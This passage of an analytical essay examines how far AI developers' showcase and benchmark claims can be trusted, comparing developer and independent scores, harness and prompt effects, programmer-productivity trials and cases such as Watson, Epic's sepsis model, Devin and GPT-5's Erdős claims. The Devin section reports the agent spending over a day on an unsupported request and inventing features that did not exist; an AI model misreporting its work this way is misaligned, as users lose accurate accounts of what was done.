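These ratios are hard to apply to AI mainly because they come from studies with control groups. Each ratio measures how much a study overstated a difference between two groups, such as patients on a drug and patients on a placebo. Most showcases have no comparison group, so the forecaster needs a believable baseline before using a ratio from medicine or education. Without one, dividing the invented billing firm's 40% saving by such a ratio would correct for a typical sponsor's influence on a comparison the firm never made.

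Developers also have more freedom than drug sponsors in choosing which results to report. After a project ends, they can decide whether to talk about speed, cost, lines of code or tests passed. Oostrom used the same standard outcomes for every trial, so her 49% excludes anything sponsors gain by highlighting their best result. There is also no register of AI showcases, so readers can't tell how many went unreported. For both reasons, the exaggeration in a typical showcase is probably larger than in a drug trial.

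However, some showcases deserve a smaller discount than these figures suggest. Psychiatric trials depend on an observer's rating of how depressed a patient is, which Oostrom notes leaves more leeway than a laboratory test. Bun's existing tests left much less leeway, because the rewritten program either passed or failed them. The ratios also don't apply to a claim that AI can do something at all, such as build a working compiler, because they measure how far an average was inflated.

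A firm that tries the billing project a year after the showcase will probably have a better model, which may make up for some of the free usage and expert help it lacks. By contrast, a drug stays the same after its trial, and Opower's later households got much the same kind of report as the early ones.

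## How far AI developers' figures differ from independent ones

Outsiders have rerun some of AI developers' tests on the same models, so forecasters don't have to rely on drug trials alone to judge how much developers exaggerate. The outsiders' results are mostly close to the developers' on tests made of fixed questions. The differences can be far larger when a model works through a task in many steps, but the harness may explain more of those differences than the developer's interest in the result does.

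### Two comparisons of benchmark scores

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own score for that model with the developer's published score.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
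| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral's score doesn't really belong in the comparison because a third party produced it and the company endorsed it. The other seven scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's.

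The lack of statistically significant gaps is only weak evidence against exaggeration. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a five-point exaggeration would have been significant for only two of the eight models, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Epoch's method also sets a higher bar for significance than it needs to. Much of the uncertainty in a score on 198 questions comes from which questions are in the set, and that part should largely cancel out because Epoch and the developers used the same questions. The small size of the gaps is better evidence. If developers routinely added five points on this test, an average gap of 1.1 points would be very surprising.

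A close match on one test doesn't show that a developer's other scores are reliable, though. The largest GPQA gap in the table, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is still well within the noise. Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version of the model. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

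Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, compared 194 pairs of developer and outside scores, each pair for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points according to SPAR, the research fellowship program that supported the project. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers, so this comparison gives forecasters no reason to trust one group's scores more than the other's.

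A five-point gap between a developer's score and an independent one matters more near the top of the scale. A developer that reports 60% when the independent figure is 55% has exaggerated slightly. If it reports 95% and the independent figure is 90%, the model makes twice as many mistakes as the developer reported.

### How both results can hold

Testers have little room to affect a GPQA score. They write a short instruction, add the question and its four possible answers, and pick a few settings. The popular software packages for running GPQA each do this slightly differently. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI reported trying several prompts and settings on one of OpenAI's open models. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

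Donahue's 15 benchmarks include others besides GPQA, and a tester's choices can matter much more on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch's post. Developers have good reason to use the harness that best suits their model, while an outsider comparing many models usually wants one harness for all. That alone would make developers' scores higher on average, even if every tester reported honestly.

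Donahue's gaps are skewed toward large positive ones, so an average of five points doesn't mean that most scores are five points too high. If three quarters of the pairs agreed exactly and the developer's figure was 20 points higher in the rest, the average gap would still be 5.0. Gaps of roughly this size do occur, such as the one of about 15 points for o3 on FrontierMath.

The skew may help explain a contradiction on the project's website. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of the model MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to an outside tester. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall mean, which can't be right if the mean is 5.0 points, the figure the project gives everywhere else. But 0.2 points may well be typical of GPQA, which would fit Epoch's finding.

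Some of the five points may come from independent scores that are too low. Outsiders often run a model through a commercial provider, and Epoch's post describes providers that cut answers short, rejected requests when busy or ignored a setting for how long the model should think. The providers were worse at serving a newer model, which is a problem because outsiders want to test new models quickly. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark depending on whether testers used MiniMax's own interface or the standard one. OpenRouter, a provider, donated credits for some of the experiments in Epoch's post, but Epoch disclosed this and kept editorial control.

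The matching is another possible source of error. Donahue used language models to decide which names in three databases referred to the same model and the same benchmark. The project grades each pair by how well the two tests correspond, with the lowest grade for pairs whose methods are explicitly different. An internal audit found 27 methodological problems, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary rule for outliers. The interval of 3.5 to 6.6 does not account for matching errors or these problems. It is also probably too narrow if many of the pairs involve the same few developers or benchmarks.

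It seems reasonable to subtract about one point from a developer's GPQA score, and perhaps five from its score on a benchmark whose setup it hasn't described. Both figures include differences in skill, software and luck as well as the effect of sponsorship.

### Most scores have no second source

These corrections are averages. A forecaster would much rather have a second measurement of the score in question, but can seldom get one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

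That party was often an outside tester rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the pairings on safety benchmarks, but 15.1% of those on agent benchmarks. Nearly all showcases involve agents, so their readers most need independent figures on agent benchmarks, where those figures are scarcest.

In 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organizations reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The difference can run in either direction, and two outside testers can disagree with each other, so this figure does not show how often developers exaggerate. The threshold also does not account for chance variation, which could exceed 5% between Epoch's repeated runs of a single setup on GPQA. Reuel and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairings with more than one reporting party, so the rate of disagreement depends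 heavily on which results they count.

Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and checked whether the records included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings, and the developers' contained none. No result on an agentic benchmark came with a record of the evaluation plan or its limits.

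The problem is worse when only the developer can run the test. Forlini found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then 2%, and by the next day 4.2% again. Nobody outside the company could tell which figure was right. Reuel and Mike Hardy, another Stanford researcher, told Forlini that the technical document published with the model didn't say how many items the test had.

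Tables that compare a new model with its rivals deserve extra caution, because the scores may come from different setups. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, and excluded 38 benchmarks from one analysis because developers had run them in conflicting ways. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (ones anyone can download). In 22 of the reports, the developer had copied some or all of its rivals' scores from other reports, and in only eight had it rerun the rivals under one setup. These counts are approximate, because language models classified the reports and no person has checked the results. A lead of two or three points in a table with copied scores could easily come from differences in setup.

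### Choosing a favorable prompt

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score just by rewording the prompt, the instruction given to the model. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured this for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. The standard benchmark for these models uses one prompt per task, and developers may supply their own.

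Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks, checked the prompts by hand, and ran six small open models on all of them. For most of the models, the published scores were above the median for these prompts. Someone who picks a sensible prompt without testing it should therefore expect a somewhat lower score than the published one.

The choice of prompt could also change the ranking. One model rose from fifth place to third with its best prompts while the others kept their defaults. Someone who chose every model's prompts could put any of the six in first place by giving that model its best prompts and the others their worst. A developer comparing its own model with rivals could in principle do this.

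The bias sometimes works against the developer. On three tasks, one family of models had published scores near the bottom of the range because the default prompts suited them badly. When the bias favors the developer, it may simply be because the developer tried several prompts while building the model and reported the one that worked best. This has the same effect as testing many private versions on a leaderboard and publishing the best one, except that customers can copy a good prompt. According to Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, a user could gain up to 10 points at almost no cost by trying even a few prompts. They tested only small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

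### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can matter far more than the prompt. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

The dispute over its harness began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the official test in July 2026. The score surprised OpenAI because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI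 turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize long histories, and the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, replied that it uses a standard approach without any provider's special settings so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable, because testing a model with a harness that discards its plans will understate what customers can get from it, but if every developer brings its own harness, the scores will also reflect differences between harnesses.

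The foundation then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping and summarizing the model's reasoning.

The foundation ran both tests itself, so sponsorship explains none of this 37-point gap. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard one, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap either. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning-effort setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other one.

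OpenAI could also choose which effort setting to report. It states in a note on its announcement that scores are the maximum at any effort level. Journalists saw a draft with a score of 98.6% for this benchmark, the same score the foundation measured at the highest setting. The 99.9% came from the "high" setting, two steps lower. Picking the best setting therefore added about a point, far less than the harness did.

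The opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement gives the 99.9% figure without mentioning the harness. The figure is accurate, but whether it is the right one depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Can Astra solve these games at all? | 99.9% |
| How does Astra compare with other companies' models through the same simple interface? | 62.7% |
| How well would Astra play similar games for a customer who turns on OpenAI's recommended settings? | 99.9% |
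| How well would it play for a customer whose software discards the model's reasoning? | 62.7%, or much less at lower effort |
| How well will Astra do on long, messy work in a company? | Neither |

The foundation itself supports the last entry by pointing out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's features but 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with Anthropic's own features. Each company can therefore cite a result in which its model beats the other's, and a reader who saw only one announcement would not know that the ranking depends on the setup.

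A good harness can come from someone other than the model's developer. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, says its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the result would be much weaker evidence if the team used the public games, because it could have adjusted its software to them. But the foundation's own tests of Astra point in the same direction.

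### Trials of whether AI speeds up programmers

AI developers use showcases to promise saved labor more often than high scores, and company and independent results on saved labor seem to differ sharply. In GitHub's trial of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, programmers finished 55.8% faster with the tool. In an independent trial by METR in 2025, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trials also differed in almost every way besides sponsorship, so the contrast doesn't show that sponsorship caused the gap.

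In GitHub's trial, 95 professional programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript from scratch, and a randomly chosen group of them had access to Copilot. The task is a common exercise with a clear end point, and nobody had to understand an existing program first.

Later trials of ordinary work inside companies found smaller gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks and less experienced developers gained more. At Microsoft, which owns GitHub, access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 12.9% to 21.8%. At Accenture, a consulting firm, the increase was 7.5% to 8.7%. The sales-data company Zoominfo ran its own trial of Copilot with 126 engineers and reported a median time saving of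 20%, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026).

METR's trial involved 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects that they knew well. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls it the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Allowing AI slowed the developers by an estimated 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

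The software developers also misjudged how AI affected their own speed. They expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Neither they nor METR had a product to sell. A showcase that relies on its team's own estimate of the labor saved, as the invented billing report does, may therefore greatly overstate the savings even if nobody involved has a tie to the AI developer.

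METR (2026) later published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users were less likely to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants worked on something else while an AI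 agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

Showcases tend to include the tasks that suit AI best, while METR's second experiment tended to lose those tasks. Task selection can therefore make an independent trial too pessimistic, much as it makes a showcase too optimistic. METR deserves some credit for publishing a result that undercut its own famous finding and for explaining the new result's flaws.

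The results are easier to compare if they all refer to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Trial | People and work | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot trial | 95 programmers writing a small web server from scratch | 44 |
| Three company field experiments | 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work | About 79 |
| Zoominfo's own trial | 126 engineers at one company | 80 |
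| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers on projects they knew well | 119 |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 82 |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new recruits from a wider range of projects | 96 |

The 79-minute figure is correct only if the extra tasks were as large as the others. They may not have been, since developers can complete more tasks just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Pull request counts have the same problem. Without a correction for this, Microsoft's increase corresponds to 82 to 89 minutes and Accenture's to 92 or 93.

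On this scale, the company field experiments and METR's second experiment roughly agree. The outliers are GitHub's exercise and METR's first trial, the two most often quoted. If sponsorship were the main reason for the contrast, the field experiments' results should be closer to GitHub's than to METR's later ones, and they aren't.

Several other differences could produce a contrast this large. METR's estimate for the returning developers changed from 19% slower to 18% faster even though the sponsor stayed the same. Better tools and more practice probably explain part of that change, but only ten of the original 16 developers returned and the confidence intervals are wide.

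Measured gains also depend on the user and the task. The field experiments found smaller gains for experienced developers, and METR's first participants were experienced developers working on code they knew well. The best evidence for the effect of the task comes from within a single experiment. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed METR's newer data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who gained the most.

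Sponsorship may still have influenced the results. GitHub, for example, chose an exercise that suited its product. Sponsorship bias could explain why the increase was larger at Microsoft than at Accenture, but so could Microsoft's engineers doing work that suited Copilot better. To separate the two explanations, a company's research team and an independent one would have to test the same tool on the same tasks with the same kind of programmer. None of these trials did that, so they cannot show how much sponsorship affects results for coding tools.

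Companies also publish figures that sound like evidence of productivity but measure how much people use AI. *Vibe Coding* cites a statement by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. That figure could be accurate whether the engineers work faster or slower than before, because it doesn't include the time they spend writing instructions and checking the results.

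For the billing project, the trial with the most similar work and people is a better guide than the one with the most independent sponsor. For a firm whose own engineers will use AI for everyday changes to a large old program, the relevant results are the field experiments and METR's later work, which suggest savings of perhaps 5% to 20%. But these trials measured people working with an assistant on tasks of a few hours or less, so they can't show whether a swarm of agents could rewrite the whole program in two weeks.

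## Testing whether the result carries over to ordinary use

The direct way to find out whether a second firm could repeat the billing result is to try it under conditions closer to that firm's own. Of the six ways to do this, each usually takes more money, access or time than the one before. An existence claim needs only the first. A rate claim also needs fresh cases and repetition, and a field claim needs nearly all six.

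### Six tests, from cheap to expensive

The cheapest test is an independent rerun, in which people without ties to the developer repeat the same task. The old billing code, the instructions and the tests already exist, so the main cost is the agents' usage. Just building the finished program, as Willison did with FastRender, costs even less, but it checks only the product and not how the agents made it. If the rerun succeeds, the original report was probably accurate, which confirms the existence claim but adds little support for the other two. A single failure is weaker evidence against the report than it seems, because if the agents succeed 30% of the time, a rerun of an honestly reported success will fail 70% of the time. The testers may also have had a different version of the model or a worse harness.

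The next test is to repeat the project without the developer's engineers and at the normal price. If it succeeds, this removes the most obvious objection to claiming that the agents work in ordinary use, although only for this task. If it fails, restoring the engineers and the free usage one at a time can show which one the project needed. If the project finishes only with the engineers, other customers will have to hire people like them. If it finishes without them but costs more than the labor it saves, the agents can do the job but are not worth buying for it.

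The third test uses new cases that the developer did not choose. An outsider might draw ten firms at random from a list of those that want to move their billing software. Ten successes out of ten would rule out any success rate below 74% at the usual 95% level. This is the first test that supports a claim about the success rate, though only for firms like those on the list. A failure suggests that the original result depended heavily on the choice of case. The outsider should also choose the definition of success and the comparison group, because a developer could easily choose these to favor its product too.

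A tester can check whether success depends on some detail of the task by changing it slightly, such as by renaming the database fields, reordering the instructions or adding a new sales tax. If performance holds, the system probably isn't relying on its memory of a similar program or on instructions tuned to one case. A sharp drop suggests that it is, unless the variant is harder. The tester should first check whether people also do worse on it.

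The fifth test is to repeat the task many times, since a billing system has to be right every month. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team of Google researchers, measured this consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

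Asking again lowered each model's score, which would not have happened if the model had always missed the same 3% of questions. The errors must have varied between tries, so a model that answered a question correctly once could still miss it the next time. For comparison, a system that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets five in a row right only 86% of the time. The exam is a hard test of consistency because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so agents that work only with text might be more consistent.

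A system that passes the consistency test can work with little supervision. A system that fails it may still be capable, but somebody has to check every result, and a field claim should account for that work.

The last test is to check again after six months. At a minimum, the tester can ask whether the firm still uses the new billing software and how much repair it has needed. If the firm has stopped using it, defects may have surfaced late, or the firm's needs may have changed in ways the software could not handle. If the AI system failed the first time, a newer model may succeed when the tester checks again, so an old failure is poor evidence about current products.

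### IBM Watson for Oncology

In the mid-2010s IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments. An IBM sales representative said the system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. These doctors could enter their own preferences even when the evidence was thin.

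Most studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. According to STAT, all but one of the studies came from paying customers, had IBM co-authors, or both. Agreement was sometimes very high. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists 96.4% for lung cancer in India. A Danish hospital that made its own comparison found about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the system.

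The figures also depended on what counted as agreement. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had complete data for 1,738 cases. Watson marked the doctors' choice "recommended" in 55% of them. Including treatments marked "for consideration" raised agreement to 84%. STAT pointed out that even perfect agreement would have shown only that Watson could match existing care. IBM had published no study of Watson's effect on patients.

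Disagreement with doctors doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the doctors may have been wrong or followed different guidelines. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson. Some of the disagreement arose because a recommended drug was unavailable in the country or not covered by insurance. Such cases are weaker evidence against Watson's medical reasoning, but they still count against a claim that it works in ordinary use, because a hospital can't act on advice to use a drug its patients can't get.

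Testing Watson on new patients at hospitals that had no part in its training would have revealed the problem, and the Danish hospital's comparison was a test of this kind. Checking again later was also useful. In South Korea, Watson agreed with doctors on 64% of advanced colorectal cancer cases until insurance began to cover newer drugs. Watson kept recommending the older treatments, and Wu and colleagues report that agreement fell to 20%.

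Fortune (2018) covered internal documents, obtained by STAT, that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson and showed that doctors and IBM researchers had trained it on hypothetical cases. IBM disputed the account, and no patients had been harmed. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to an investment firm, according to AIwire's *IBM Sells Watson Health Assets to Francisco Partners* (2022).

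### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, built a tool to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

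*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. A patient who triggered an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

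Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. By that standard, a tool can do well by picking up signs that doctors have already noticed the problem. The Michigan team ignored scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. A warning could have helped most with patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but the tool flagged only 183 such patients among the 2,552 with sepsis.

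Testing on new patients might not have revealed this if the testers had kept Epic's definition of sepsis, so they also had to choose their own.

Michigan was only one site, however. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of this version have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Some hospitals may therefore have gotten roughly the performance Epic promised, but they could not know without testing the tool on their own patients.

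Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The favorable result is more convincing because the team included Singh and at least one other author of the critical 2021 study. Dismissing Epic's figures for the second version because of its experience with the first would have been a mistake.

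Even with a good AUC, the tool gives hospitals many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. All four health systems had tuned the tool on their own past patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the tool caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

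### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* also put the model's score in the 90th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The exam's organizers publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 ranked much lower against other groups of test-takers.

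| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 15th |

Martínez gives both figures for the people who passed. The last two rows also assume that scores follow a normal distribution. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated the percentile reject his conclusion. But the February group is clearly weak, and the original claim needed a better comparison even if some numbers in the table are open to doubt.

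Testing the claim required a comparison group that the developer had not chosen. Rerunning the exam would not have revealed the problem. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got the same score, 158 out of 200, though he questioned how the original team had graded the essays.

Even a correct percentile would have been little evidence of how well GPT-4 could do legal work. Salaudeen and colleagues use OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" on exams as an example of a broad claim based on a narrow test. They recommend asking what the developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a weak comparison group can make a new model look better than it is just as easily.

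### Cognition's Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Wu (2024) wrote there that the company had tried Devin on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and that "it could do those too!" He also reported that Devin fixed 13.86% of a random sample of bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. Most people could not check these claims because Cognition was offering only early access.

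In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described a trial of Devin at their company, Answer.AI. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks they gave it and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The first two tasks went well, so the team would have reported a perfect record if they had stopped there. Devin completed only one of the next 18, and the team could not predict which tasks would work. When they asked for something that a web-hosting service didn't support, Devin spent over a day on it and made up features that did not exist.

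Another customer had a similar experience. tuliren (2024) spent $212 on ten tasks in *Testing Devin* and got one full success, on the simplest task, and one partial success.

Using fresh tasks was the right test, and a small team completed it in a month. Three of the 20 tasks succeeded, or 15%, which is very close to the 13.86% on SWE-bench that Cognition had already reported in its own announcement. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with any rate from about 3% to 38%. Still, readers who relied on the benchmark rate instead of the Upwork job would have expected roughly what outsiders found.

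Answer.AI's tasks may have been harder than average for Devin, since several involved Answer.AI's own programming tools. But many firms have their own tools, so a claim about how well Devin performs in ordinary use has to cover work with them.

*Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025), a follow-up to the first trial, called the $500 monthly fee a good investment and compared Devin to three to five interns per engineer. Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. A product that often fails can be worth the money if its failures waste little time. If a success saves three hours and a failure wastes half an hour, Devin saves time overall when it succeeds on more than 14% of tasks. If a failure wastes three hours, Devin has to succeed on more than half. At Answer.AI, one person spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before writing it without Devin in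 about 90 minutes.

These trials say little about current agents. The Bun rewrite of 2026 was far beyond anything Devin managed for Answer.AI.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing problems, many of which remain open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which were already solved, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). When his website listed a problem as open, it meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

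In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had helped with ten Erdős problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted his post.

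Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, slightly understated the value of the model's work by writing that it had simply scraped answers off the internet. Bloom had started his list because such solutions were hard to keep track of, and a tool that finds them is useful to mathematicians. In the following months, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly through similar searches, according to a tally that the mathematician Terence Tao started.

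A message to Bloom before the announcement would have prevented the mistake, but rerunning GPT-5 probably would not have, since it could have found the same papers again. A proper test would use fresh problems for which specialists had already searched the literature and found no solution.

The unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, was such a problem. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture was so well known that a forgotten solution was very unlikely. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Anyone who ignored OpenAI's mathematical claims after the October mistake would have missed a real breakthrough seven months later.

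Outsiders could check the proof without trusting OpenAI, as a computer can with some other proofs, but it establishes only an existence claim.

### A claim that held up

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has passed a demanding test in ordinary use. Its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, ranks the model among its best tools.

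In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

This is much stronger evidence than a showcase because DeepMind could not choose the storms, and the model had to forecast each one before anyone knew what would happen. The official forecasts are also a tough standard, since the center's forecasters can consult DeepMind's model along with their other tools. The comparison covers only part of one season, and 30% is the largest margin, not the average. Still, a forecaster who had heavily discounted the model because of DeepMind's stake in it would have made a mistake.

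### What famous failures cannot show

Watson and Devin are well known partly because they disappointed people. Demonstrations that hold up are less likely to become famous, so failures will be overrepresented in a list of famous cases. Suppose 10 of 100 showcases are badly misleading. If journalists later revisit five of those 10 but only two of the 90 sound ones, five of the seven famous cases (71%) will be failures, although the true rate is 10%.

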